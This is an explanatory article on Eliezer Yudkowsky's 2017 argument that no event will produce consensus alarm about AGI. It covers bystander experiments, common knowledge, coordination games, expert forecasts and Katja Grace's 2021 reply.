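# The Argument That No Event Will Produce Consensus Alarm About AGI

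## What the argument claims and how an alarm is supposed to work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions also include physical labour, and some require that the system cost no more than a human worker, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Researchers have long argued about when AGI will arrive and whether it makes sense to prepare beforehand. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published an essay against delaying that preparation. People often shorten its thesis to "there is no fire alarm for AGI".

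The claim is that no event short of a running AGI will make it common knowledge that AGI is near and that acting on this is socially acceptable. There will be signs, but each will be open to dispute, and people will never find that all their colleagues agree. Anyone who waits for that agreement before acting will therefore act too late or never. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who accepts about half of the essay and rejects the rest, took it to mean that no AI development will give the world common knowledge that "freaking out about AGI is socially acceptable instead of embarrassing".

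Yudkowsky argued against the waiting strategy, a plan to start acting on AGI only once some future sign shows that it is near. People who follow the field have many candidates for that sign. An indicator is anything they measure or watch because they think it shows how near AGI is, such as test scores or expert forecasts. A capability milestone is a feat by an AI system that observers can see, such as winning at Go. A warning shot is an incident in which an AI system does serious harm or nearly does. According to the argument, all of these may occur, but none will produce a consensus alarm, meaning common knowledge that AGI is near and that acting on this is socially acceptable. In this debate, a "fire alarm" is an event that produces a consensus alarm.

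Three other claims sound similar to this one, and it is easy to mistake a refutation of one of them for a refutation of the argument. One is that there will be no evidence. Yudkowsky expected evidence and compared it to smoke coming from under a door. Such evidence can give a careful person good reason to revise an estimate while others still argue about whether the smoke is just steam.

The argument allows for many people being afraid of AI. The theory behind it starts from people who are afraid and hide it. Yudkowsky also allowed for an open public panic, though he thought its timing would have nothing to do with how near AGI was. Millions of people can worry about AI without there being consensus alarm, if each worries about something different and is unsure what others think.

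The last is that no event will change policy. A parliament can respond to an AI accident by passing a law about accidents, even if the members who vote for it privately think AGI is a century away. Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about institutions, but for separate reasons. A new law counts against the claim about alarms only if its supporters passed it because they openly agreed that AGI was near.

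### The smoke-filled room

The metaphor comes from a social psychology experiment. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire and then let white smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, and others sat with two actors who had been told to stay passive. In eight further sessions, three students sat together, and none of them knew what was coming.

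Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with the two passive actors. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it grew thick enough to make the students cough.

If each student in the groups of three had behaved as the lone students did, a group would have stayed silent only when all three members were among the 25% who do nothing. The chance of that is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so about 98% of groups should have made a report. Only three of the eight groups did. Eight groups make a small sample, but luck is not a serious explanation, because on those odds five or more of the eight groups would stay silent roughly once in twenty million repeats.

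Yudkowsky attributes the silence to pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group hides their own worry and takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. A student notices the smoke but isn't sure what it is. To avoid looking foolish over nothing, the student keeps a straight face and glances at the others to see how they are reacting. The others do the same, so each student sees two calm faces, takes them as evidence that there is no danger, and becomes a little calmer. The sessions with actors show only how other people's calm affects a student, because the actors were faking theirs from the start. In the groups of three, the students also produced the false calm themselves.

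The loop can be explained in two ways, which differ on what an alarm would have to do. The students may be worried but ashamed to show it, or they may never become properly worried because relaxed company leads them to interpret the smoke as harmless. Grace notes that the experimenters favoured something closer to the second explanation, and that students who stayed put in groups reportedly said afterwards that it had probably not been smoke. Clearer evidence should correct a misreading, but it may do little for people who are ashamed, because they need permission to show their worry.

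Yudkowsky favored shame as the explanation, and his argument for it does not depend on the experiment. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Yet he thought that people who hesitate over smoke will leave calmly when an alarm rings. If they hesitated for lack of evidence, smoke should move them more than an alarm does. He concluded that an alarm works by letting people know that everyone has heard it and that nobody will look silly for leaving. This argument assumes that people do leave when real alarms ring, which Grace doubts. The 1968 figures cannot settle the matter, because both explanations predict a drop from 75% to 10%.

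The room also differs from the AGI case because a single report is enough to bring help, so a student might stay seated because they expect somebody else to go. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*, a psychological study from Harvard and Oxford, models this as a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which each bystander does best if another one responds. It predicts that people will deliberately shirk when they think others feel compelled to help. An alarm that everybody hears would not fix this kind of inaction and could make it worse. The fire-alarm argument applies best where one person's action is of little use unless others join in, as with a pause in development that competitors would also have to observe.

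### Common knowledge and common belief

The discussion so far has relied on the term "common knowledge", which has a technical meaning. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Varieties of interpersonal compatibility of beliefs* (1999) credits the pioneering accounts to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969 and the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1976.

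*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) illustrates the difference between common knowledge and ordinary shared knowledge. The residents of an apartment building look out through cracks in their drapes and see someone vandalise the courtyard. Every resident knows about the vandalism, but none knows that the others know, so it is not common knowledge, however blatant it was. It would have been common knowledge if they had all been standing in the courtyard, in view of one another.

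The classic illustration of why the endless chain matters, which the same paper retells, has two divisions of an army camped apart. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone is routed. One general sends a messenger with the hour of attack. The message arrives, but the sender cannot be sure that it did, and so may hold back. The receiver realizes this and sends a confirmation, but cannot be sure that it arrives. If the first general confirms the confirmation, he has the same doubt about his new message. No finite number of messages gives the generals common knowledge.

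A public event creates common knowledge all at once. When two people watch something happen in view of each other, each can work out as many layers of "she knows that he knows" as the occasion requires. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. In their second study, participants watched short videos, for example of two security guards who see a coffee spill, either in direct view of each other or each hidden behind a bookshelf. The researchers asked whether a commentator was right to credit the guards with a belief about beliefs nested eighteen layers deep, which is far more than anyone can hold in mind. 89.5% of participants agreed when the guards had been in view of each other, and 17.5% agreed when each had watched from hiding. The difference was smaller in the first study, which used written stories. There, 63.3% accepted the deeply nested belief after a public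 event, and 23.3% accepted it when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge.

People also act on the distinction. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) offered participants a risky joint venture with a partner. More of them tried it when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told both, or when each had learned the payoffs separately. The loudspeaker is the closest thing in this literature to a fire alarm, because it gave participants no extra information about the payoffs themselves.

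Taken literally, though, common knowledge requires certainty at every layer, and hardly anything in public life would qualify. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed a weaker notion that allows some doubt. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, define it for a given probability p. An event is common p-belief when everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on at every further layer. When p equals 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

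Monderer and Samet also found an equivalent definition that avoids the infinite list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. The ringing of a loud bell is p-evident for a high p because people rarely fail to notice it. A fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone believe the fact with probability at least p. This is a decent formal description of an alarm, which is hard to miss, is known to be hard to miss, and leads everyone to the same conclusion.

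### A two-person example

Suppose Ana and Ben run rival laboratories and are both uneasy about AGI. Each can either wait or act, for example by halting a risky project and publicly explaining why. If both act, each gains 1. If only one acts, that person loses 3, through damage to their reputation and lost ground to the rival. Waiting yields 0 whatever the other does. Ana's payoffs are shown below, and Ben's are the same with the roles reversed.

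| | Ben acts | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana acts | +1 | −3 |
| Ana waits | 0 | 0 |

This is a coordination problem, which *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes from problems of altruism. Neither person has to make a sacrifice for the other, and both would be glad to end up in the top left corner. If Ana thinks Ben will act with probability q, her expected gain from acting is q × 1 − (1 − q) × 3 = 4q − 3, which is positive only if q is above 3/4.

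Now suppose a frightening sign appears that some experts call the beginning of the end and others call a parlour trick. Ana is alarmed, and guesses that the probability Ben will act is 0.6. Her expected gain from acting is 4 × 0.6 − 3 = −0.6, so she waits. Ben makes the same guess about her and waits too. Both guesses were too high, since neither person acts when both reason this way.

If it is replaced with a sign that says little about AGI but that everyone reads the same way, Ana and Ben both know that people in their position respond to it, and each puts the probability that the other will act at 0.95. The expected gain from acting is 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.8, so both act. The strength of the evidence about AGI is not part of this calculation. This is the logic behind Yudkowsky's remark about smoke and alarms, and it shows the role of p in common p-belief. If a p-evident event exists with p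 above 3/4, the plan "act when it happens" sustains itself, because Ana, having noticed the event, is more than 75% sure that Ben has noticed it too and is following the plan. She therefore expects to gain by following it, and the same is true for Ben.

The example assumes that a disputed sign leaves q as low as 0.6. A model in Kajii and Morris shows that a small difference in private information can stop two well-informed people from counting on each other, even when they look at nearly the same evidence. The model can be pictured as a circular dial with one narrow sector marked "safe" and the rest marked "danger". Ana and Ben each have their own reading. If their readings are always identical, danger is common knowledge whenever it is real. Suppose instead that the two readings can differ by up to a hundredth of the circle in either direction.

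Ana can be 75% sure that Ben's reading lies outside the safe sector only if her own is at least 1/200 of the dial beyond the edge. If Ben's reading is also that far out, he is equally sure about hers. For Ana to be 75% sure that he is, her reading must be another 1/200 further out, and each extra layer of belief about belief adds the same distance on both sides of the sector. After at most a hundred layers, no reading on the dial is far enough out. So the danger is not common belief at the 75% level even when both readings point directly away from the safe sector, where each person is certain of the danger and certain that the other is certain. The same happens for any p above one half, though a lower p requires more layers.

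The dial is only a rough model, since nobody counts a hundred layers. The experiments with the security guards suggest that when people witness an event together, they go straight from "we both saw it" to full mutual understanding without counting at all. But when Ana and Ben each study a technical result in their own offices and judge it for themselves, their situation is much closer to that of the residents behind the drapes.

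A more important omission is that the example fixes the gain from acting together at 1, when it should depend on how great the danger is. If g is that gain, acting is worthwhile when q is above 3/(3 + g). The threshold is 3/4 when g is 1, 1/2 when g is 3, and 1/4 when g is 9. So the disputed sign that left both people waiting at q = 0.6 would lead both to act if it also persuaded them that g was above 2. Reducing the penalty for acting alone from 3 to 1 would also lower the threshold to 1/2, even with g still at 1. Strong evidence can thus make up for a lack of agreement, and a few people who act early can reduce the penalty for those who follow. This is a gap in the argument, because people could begin to act in numbers without any consensus alarm, though it does not show that consensus alarm will ever occur.

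The other omission works against the optimist. Both people waiting is still an equilibrium, whatever the sign. If Ana is sure that Ben will wait, she loses 3 by acting, even when both know for certain, and know that they both know, that AGI is a year away. To act together, they need a shared expectation about what people do when they learn of the danger, as well as knowledge of the danger itself. Fire drills create that expectation in a school. The nearest substitute for AGI is to agree on the response in advance. An agreed alarm point is an observable event that people have decided beforehand to treat as the signal to act. A threshold commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated measure if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Both are meant to raise q before the sign appears, when nobody has to look foolish yet.

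### A test for later events

To count as the consensus alarm that Yudkowsky said would never sound, an event must meet all five conditions that follow from the theory.

1. The sign is public. People must be able to see it, and to see that others see it. A result that circulates inside one company fails here, however alarming it is.
2. Most researchers, company heads and governments read it as showing that AGI is near. "Near" has to mean something, and Yudkowsky spoke of signs ten, five or two years ahead, so agreement that AGI will come some time this century is too loose. "Most" matters as well: if one stubborn professor could spoil the alarm, the claim would be true and worthless.
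3. Each of these groups knows that the others read it this way. Nobody can check an infinite chain, so this asks for only one layer of it. Even that calls for joint statements, published surveys or official documents, because a person's own feeling that "everyone realises it now" is poor evidence. The participants in the study by De Freitas and colleagues put their confidence in such mutual beliefs at 30 to 36%, where the right answer was zero, even when each guard had watched alone from behind a bookshelf.
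4. Acting on it no longer costs reputation. The thing to look at is what happens to those who move first, and whether their peers answer them with arguments or with ridicule.
5. It comes early enough to help. The time between a sign and the arrival of AGI is the lead time, and it has to be long enough for the work that people put off. Until AGI arrives nobody can measure it, so any verdict on this point is provisional.

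Some of the five conditions can be met while others are not. It may become respectable to say that AGI is five years away while half the field still thinks this is nonsense, in which case the fourth condition is met and the second is not. A slow build-up of events can also meet the conditions when a single event does not. Yudkowsky denied that possibility too, since he expected no moment before the end when there would be clear agreement, so it is fair to ask whether the conditions are met by a given date as well as whether a particular event meets them.

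## The original argument of October 2017

Yudkowsky wrote against people who put off work on AGI safety because AGI seemed too far away for the work to be useful. He thought they had an unstated strategy of waiting. He argued that a long wait does not justify doing nothing, that nobody can tell how long the wait will be, and that no later event will settle the question. MIRI, the institute he co-founded, announced the essay in its newsletter of 16 October 2017 and quoted his forecast that people are "probably going to occupy our present epistemic state until very near the end".

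### Aliens due in thirty years

Yudkowsky borrowed his opening comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers picked up signals from an alien spaceship that was going to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Anyone with a good reason to wait could produce a timetable showing how long before the landing each task should start. Nobody had such a timetable for AGI, so he concluded that people were procrastinating. He asked anyone who believed nothing could be done yet to spend two hours by the clock looking for something that could.

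In the comparison with an alien ship, everybody knows that the ship exists and when it will land. The people who wanted to postpone work on AGI doubted that it was coming and that anyone knew when, so the comparison shows only that "thirty years" is a bad excuse for waiting. It doesn't show how to divide effort between now and later.

A timetable also has to allow for lead time. Suppose preparing for AGI takes six years, and there is a 50% chance of a clear sign three years before it arrives and a 50% chance of no sign at all. Someone who waits for the sign completes half the work if it comes and none if it doesn't, so on average they complete a quarter. Someone who starts today completes all of it if AGI is at least six years away.

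Defenders of delay can reply that late work goes faster, because by then researchers know what kind of machine they are dealing with. If it goes twice as fast, three years are enough and the expected share rises to a half. Working even faster can't raise it further, because half the time there is no sign. And if half-finished preparation is worthless, the original quarter falls to zero. This calculation doesn't depend on other people's opinions, so someone who reads the sign correctly and doesn't mind looking foolish can still run out of time.

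### The Wright brothers and Fermi

Anyone who plans to wait until AGI is near has to be able to see it coming, but Yudkowsky argued that even inventors fail to foresee their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. According to Yudkowsky, people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and they feel the same way whether the invention is fifty years away or two.

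Both anecdotes are somewhat weaker than they seem. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, traced them through the footnotes of the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The evidence for the Wright story is a speech that Wilbur gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, seven years after the remark. He may have improved the story or misremembered it. He may also have said it once in a bad mood, without meaning it as a forecast. In any case, the remark was private, so it is little evidence of how far to trust the predictions that experts publish.

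Fermi's 90% comes from a conversation in which he called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Asked what he meant, he answered "ten percent". His fellow physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird points out that one in ten such forecasts should come true, so Fermi may have judged the odds quite well. Yudkowsky also recalled Fermi saying in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admitted that he had not kept the citation, so this recollection deserves little weight.

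A reader replied to Aird that Fermi's accuracy was irrelevant, because four years or less before the reactor ran, the leading expert still lacked most of the information that would settle whether it could run. That seems right, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on it, since a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give no useful warning.

The bigger weakness is how the cases were chosen. People looked for examples of experts being wrong and found a few. Aird notes that they would probably have found some whether experts were right 99% or 1% of the time. Another reader offered the partial defence that if flight and nuclear energy are among the hundred most important technologies, at least 2% took nearly everyone by surprise. This shows that an expert's confidence doesn't guarantee that the expert is right, but it doesn't show that surprise is the normal case, as Yudkowsky claimed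 when he called it the way "the history of technology has usually played out".

### Who can see how near it is

Yudkowsky next argued that the date of an invention depends on the people who know the most, while nearly everyone who guesses at the date knows much less. Three months before the first nuclear reactor started up, Fermi knew it would work, but a physicist outside the project would probably still have said it was decades away. So when an ordinary AI researcher can't see how to build AGI, that is weak evidence about whether the leading project can.

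How much this matters depends on how far the leaders are ahead of what they publish. Aird thought the comparison with the atomic bomb was strained, since the bomb was a wartime secret and AI laboratories in 2020 were publishing freely. One reply was that the comparison should rest on how open the field will be when the last advances come, and that OpenAI was already becoming less open. A machine learning practitioner who commented on Yudkowsky's essay judged the gap by how new conference papers surprised her. They showed her things she hadn't known were possible about as often as they presented as new things she had assumed were already done. If secret research were far ahead, she would have expected one kind of surprise to be more common. Any researcher can repeat her test, though it can't detect a very recent lead.

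Experts also tend to judge the future by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go to reach a time when everything the whole research community could do with neural networks would take one graduate student today a week. The most common answer was five. An engineer at the frontier never notices the work getting easier, because companies pay such people to do whatever is still hard. Yudkowsky saw the same sense of difficulty in the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1933 remark that energy from the atom was "moonshine", made when physicists had to split atoms laboriously by hand. This argument is a good reason to ignore an expert's sense of difficulty, but not a reason to think AGI is close, because the speed at which old feats become easy is weak evidence of how many new ones are still missing.

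### The panel and the two-year question

The essay recounts a conference panel where well-known AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, except for two who kept quiet. Yudkowsky stood up and asked the panel to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers.

One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. For example, in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. The best programs scored between 50 and 60%, little better than guessing, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90%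 in two years. Within a few months, a program scored about 70%.

Both forecasts held for their two years. Language models passed 90% on the original Winograd schemas in 2019, less than a year after the deadline, and the test no longer separates strong systems from weak ones. Progress on the dishwasher task has been slower. By 2026 robot makers had released videos of their machines unloading a dishwasher, but a company's video of a single kitchen is poor evidence that a robot can do it in an unfamiliar home without breaking any plates.

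Yudkowsky cared more about the silence than the answers. He took it to show that the panel's talk of decades wasn't based on a model of future progress, since anyone who can rule things out for ten years should find two-year predictions easier. But he had asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which requires finding the exact edge of what is possible. A running coach can be certain that nobody will finish a marathon in one hour next year without knowing what the record will be. The panel may likewise have been sure about distant feats but unsure where the edge was. They also had a reason to keep quiet, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky joked that Hassabis would have his company do whatever they named.

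The coach has a scale on which everyone agrees how far two hours is from one, but the panel had no such scale for how far a dishwasher was from AGI. Yudkowsky's suspicion seems fair on this point, even if a few seconds of silence can't prove it.

### A survey with two answers

As further evidence that experts had no settled model, Yudkowsky cited the survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017). Katja Grace, who led the survey, later criticised his essay. In May and June 2016 her team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied.

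Most respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% probability after 45 years. A randomly chosen minority answered the same question about every *occupation*, and their forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. Yudkowsky gave the figures as 44 and 121, perhaps because a year had passed since the survey. The two dates are far apart and in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for tasks should be the later one.

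Yudkowsky thought people were giving numbers they had no way to estimate, guided by what they felt they were supposed to say. A commenter suggested instead that earlier questions had influenced the answers about occupations. The people who got that question had first estimated when machines would take over several specific jobs, and then a job they thought would be automated especially late. Having spread those dates out, they had to put "all occupations" near the end to be consistent.

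AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the survey team's results page, confirms the order of the questions, and its figures fit the commenter's account. The median respondent put a 50% chance of automation 10 years away for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. People who were asked about tasks, without first being asked about specific occupations, gave a median answer of 40 years. Those who were asked about specific occupations first gave a median of 90 years for all occupations. Someone who has just answered 50 years for AI researchers is unlikely to answer 40 for all occupations.

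Another result on the same page makes the social explanation look less necessary. When AI Impacts asked when the chance of AI being able to do all tasks would reach 50%, the median answer was 40 years away. When they asked other respondents for the chance in 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Neither wording is more embarrassing, yet the forecasts differed. So the survey supports Yudkowsky's claim that the numbers were flimsy, but gives little support to his explanation of why. The commenter agreed that respondents had evidently not thought for five minutes.

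Yudkowsky did not discuss the survey answers that bear most directly on pluralistic ignorance. Forecasts varied enormously, yet more than half of the respondents asked about timing thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. In the same confidential survey, Grace and colleagues found that 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less. AI Impacts noted that public talk alone made it hard to tell whether a view belonged to a loud minority or to a much larger group that was mostly silent. When about half of a field wants more safety research and most members misjudge how far their colleagues' forecasts differ from their own, people might keep their alarm to themselves because everyone else seems calm.

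### Why early milestones mislead

Uncertain forecasts would matter less if some capability milestone could correct them. Many people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using methods that had little use outside chess. People learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly they learned that chess was easier than it had looked.

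Yudkowsky argued that this will keep happening because of a selection effect. Suppose ten feats look equally hard, but a few have an easy shortcut nobody has noticed. Engineers will tend to achieve those few first, so the earliest impressive results come disproportionately from the tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated. People who complain that critics "move the goalposts" after every success overlook this effect, since it is often reasonable to think less of a task once a simple program has done it.

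AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was a harder case. Some people had named Go in advance as something they would see shortly before the end. Yudkowsky read the paper describing the program and thought its methods were fairly general, so he took the result more seriously than Deep Blue's win. But he admitted that he didn't know whether a win at Go comes ten years before AGI, and that anyone could plausibly claim Go had just been easier than expected.

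A small calculation shows how two careful people can watch the same match and come away far apart. Carla and Dan each think there is a 20% chance that general methods, which would work on most tasks, are near. They agree that if so, a machine will achieve a certain feat with 90% probability. They disagree about how likely the feat is if general methods are *not* near. Carla suspects a shortcut and says 60%, while Dan doubts there is one and says 10%. Then a machine does it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that general methods are near is

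- for Carla, (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66, or 27%;
- for Dan, (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%.

Dan and Carla agreed completely before the feat, and neither has made a mistake. They now disagree only because of the 60% and the 10%, which are guesses about shortcuts that nobody had yet found. Dan may want to act, while Carla can sincerely tell him that very little has happened.

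### What scientists say would convince them

Yudkowsky claimed that leading scientists had already revealed, in articles dismissing the worry, what would change their minds. He did not name the articles. By his reading, the scientists would believe AGI was near when they personally saw how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI system impressed them in the ways that still seemed magical, such as being good company in conversation.

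He thought all of these signs would come too late. Only the people about to build AGI will see how to build it, and work at the frontier never stops feeling difficult, for the reason already given about what companies pay for. He also wrote that a machine that seems smart in conversation would simply be an AGI, but this was too quick. Chatbots now converse fluently, so a sign he placed at the very end came earlier than he expected. People still argue about whether AGI is near, as one would expect from his main thesis.

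He then turned to how people would respond if a sign did appear. His "law of continued failure" holds that when an institution fails massively, the next shock will not make it competent. A country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit number will probably keep doing so after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to learn from the theft would have known better beforehand. Likewise, he expected authorities who answered talk of extinction by bringing up the security of self-driving cars to respond the same way after the next warning. He had seen a mild form of this in MIRI's early fundraising. People who gave one year usually gave the next, while people who planned to give "next year" often still had the same plan a year later.

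The law usefully counters the hope that everything will fall into place once people are frightened, but it fits poorly with the rest of the essay. If people stay in their seats because they are afraid of looking foolish, they already know what to do, and a sign that removed the embarrassment could change their behaviour overnight. The law predicts no such change. Yudkowsky could reply that people freed from embarrassment would act, but badly. That is plausible for governments, but less so for a researcher who has privately wanted to work on safety for years. He also conceded that some of the students who said they would donate "later" were right to wait, and did donate once they had jobs.

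He asked readers who were unsure what was holding them back to imagine that they and everyone else on Earth thought there was a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting now felt much easier in that case, their hesitation had never really been about the date.

### Where the reasoning has gaps

Even if every sign is disputed, it does not follow from that alone that people will never agree before the end. Suppose Carla and Dan see a second feat, independent of the first, and each judges it by the percentages they used for the first. Carla goes to 36% and Dan to 95%, so they are further apart than they were. But after ten such feats Carla is at 94%, and the two mostly agree. If she instead decides after each feat that it must have been easy all along, and raises her 60% to 90%, she will stay at 20% forever. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires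 either that people keep explaining successes away or that AGI arrives before enough successes accumulate. Both are possible, and he gave reasons to expect them, but the ambiguity of any one milestone doesn't establish either, because they are claims about how people behave and how fast the technology moves.

An indicator can be useful to the person watching it even if it convinces no one else. A foundation can decide to double its safety grants when an AI passes a certain test, and a company can halt a project because of a result that outsiders never see. Fermi's ten percent estimate produced no consensus among physicists in 1939, but that summer Leo Szilard, who took the danger seriously, helped draft the letter about uranium that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. The essay's argument about embarrassment is strongest against people who wait for others before acting, so the objection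 about lead time is the better one against someone willing to act alone on a private indicator.

The claim is also hard to test because Yudkowsky made an exception for "an actual running AGI". Suppose a system appears in 2030 that is so impressive that every government agrees AGI is near. A defender could say that this system *was* the AGI, and since definitions vary, nobody could easily prove otherwise. Preventing this requires fixing the definition beforehand. A system that convinces everybody while falling well short of that definition would then refute the claim.

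Yudkowsky also varied in how certain he sounded. At one point he wrote that there isn't going to be a fire alarm, "Period." Later he allowed that future events might change everyone's state of knowledge, though he couldn't see how. The milder claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to support his advice not to wait for agreement. Even if agreement did come, he argued, plenty of people would then be working on the problem, and anyone who had waited would have missed the years when one more person mattered most.

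### A constant chance per year

In an early reply, a researcher at MIRI accepted the practical conclusion but defended the forecasters. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of rolls is twenty. After thirty failures, the expected number of further rolls is still twenty, because past rolls don't affect later ones. The same is true just before the roll that succeeds, so a person who estimates correctly every time will still say "about twenty more" with one roll to go.

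If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, "still far off" can be a reasonable answer until just before it arrives. The Wright story therefore doesn't show that the estimate of fifty years was unreasonable. A 2% chance each year gives an expected wait of fifty years, but also a 4% chance of success within two years (1 − 0.98²). So about one in twenty-five people who correctly say "fifty years" will see the event happen within two, and essays tend to quote those people.

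Waiting is still risky if AGI's arrival is like the roll of the die. The estimate of the time remaining never falls, so anyone who waits for it to fall before preparing will never start. With a one-in-twenty chance each year, the probability that AGI arrives within six years is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Even if someone is right to expect twenty years, they will be caught unprepared about one time in four if they need six years to prepare and put off starting.

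AI may not resemble a die, however. Earlier rolls don't affect later ones, whereas research builds up, and someone who can measure its progress should be able to shorten their estimate of the time remaining as it advances. Yudkowsky expected each breakthrough to leave people as unsure as before about how many more they needed, which is close to treating AI as a die. The practitioner who kept track of her surprises thought there was a little more to go on. She saw steady improvement on individual tasks, very weak transfer from one task to another, and a need for new theory, though she could not predict when it would come.

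### The predictions

Most of the essay's forecasts are specific enough to compare with later events.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| No event short of a running AGI makes people agree that it is ten, five or two years away. | An event that meets the five conditions for a consensus alarm |
| After each breakthrough, it is as hard as before to say how many more AGI requires. | Experts' estimates draw together as the technology advances |
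| Near the end it may become respectable to say that AGI is 10 or 15 years off, but others still protest. | The protests die out well before AGI |
| Heads of major research groups still deride the fear of extinction and point to problems such as biased loan decisions. | Most of them voice the fear themselves |
| The average machine learning researcher still sees AGI as an enormous, distant challenge. | Surveys in which the typical researcher expects it within a few years |
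| Any general panic has nothing to do with real timelines, starts with something like a Hollywood film and fixes on minor dangers. | Public fear that follows real advances and concerns serious dangers |
| Authorities that handle today's evidence badly handle the next sign badly too. | A government or company that changes course competently after one event |
| Anyone who proposes a fire alarm is contradicted by the next person to propose one. | Independent proposals that name the same sign and the same lead time |

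Of these claims, Yudkowsky was most confident that no event would bring agreement. The picture of the final years, with its protesting experts, comes from a scenario he said he made up to be concrete. He also gave considerable weight to a very different scenario, in which outsiders see almost nothing until a secret project succeeds, just as most of the world knew nothing of the atomic bomb until Hiroshima.

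Several of the forecasts concern what people will be saying "near the end", and nobody can tell when that is until AGI arrives. If the heads of the major research groups came to share the fear, a defender could say that the end was not yet near and that they would change their minds again. But a public reversal by most of them would count against Yudkowsky whatever the date, because he wrote that such people would *still* be deriding the fear, which implies that he expected their attitude to last.

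## Replies, proposed warning signs and scenarios, 2018 to 2022

Yudkowsky assumed that fire alarms get people out of buildings, and argued that AGI will not have one. In September 2021 Katja Grace published a long reply questioning that assumption. She was agnostic about whether some event would one day work as an alarm for AGI, but thought the question mattered little, because people seldom escape any danger, including fire, by waiting for a single signal that frees everyone from embarrassment at once.

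### What gets people out of a building

People often ignore fire alarms. Grace found Twitter posts, spanning a few months, from people sitting through alarms in an airport, a hospital and a subway station. In a filmed rerun of the 1968 smoke experiment, participants who sat with passive actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. Some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals even though they could see smoke and hear the alarm.

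Anyone can collect anecdotes that fit a theory, but a controlled experiment points the same way. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, gave 150 people a dull image-matching task and set off a fire alarm ten minutes in. Some participants were alone. Others stood beside an actor who glanced at the alarm and carried on, or beside one who walked out. Half did all this in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. The study's totals and odds ratios imply that these numbers walked to the exit:

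| | Real room | Virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| With an actor who stayed | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| With an actor who left | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

In the real room, the presence of one calm companion cut the share of people who left from 68% to 12%. Latané and Darley found a similar drop with smoke and no alarm. Only a fifth of the people in the real room thought the alarm was part of the experiment, so suspicion explains little of the drop.

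This result is hard to explain with Yudkowsky's account of how an alarm works. Both people heard the siren and knew the other had heard it, yet the participant still copied the actor. A defender can answer that they had common knowledge of a noise but not that it meant "leave". That seems right, but it implies that a siren alone doesn't create agreement about leaving. In the third group, that agreement came from seeing a person walk to the door. Eight of the 25 people who were alone in the real room also stayed, though they had no companion to look foolish in front of.

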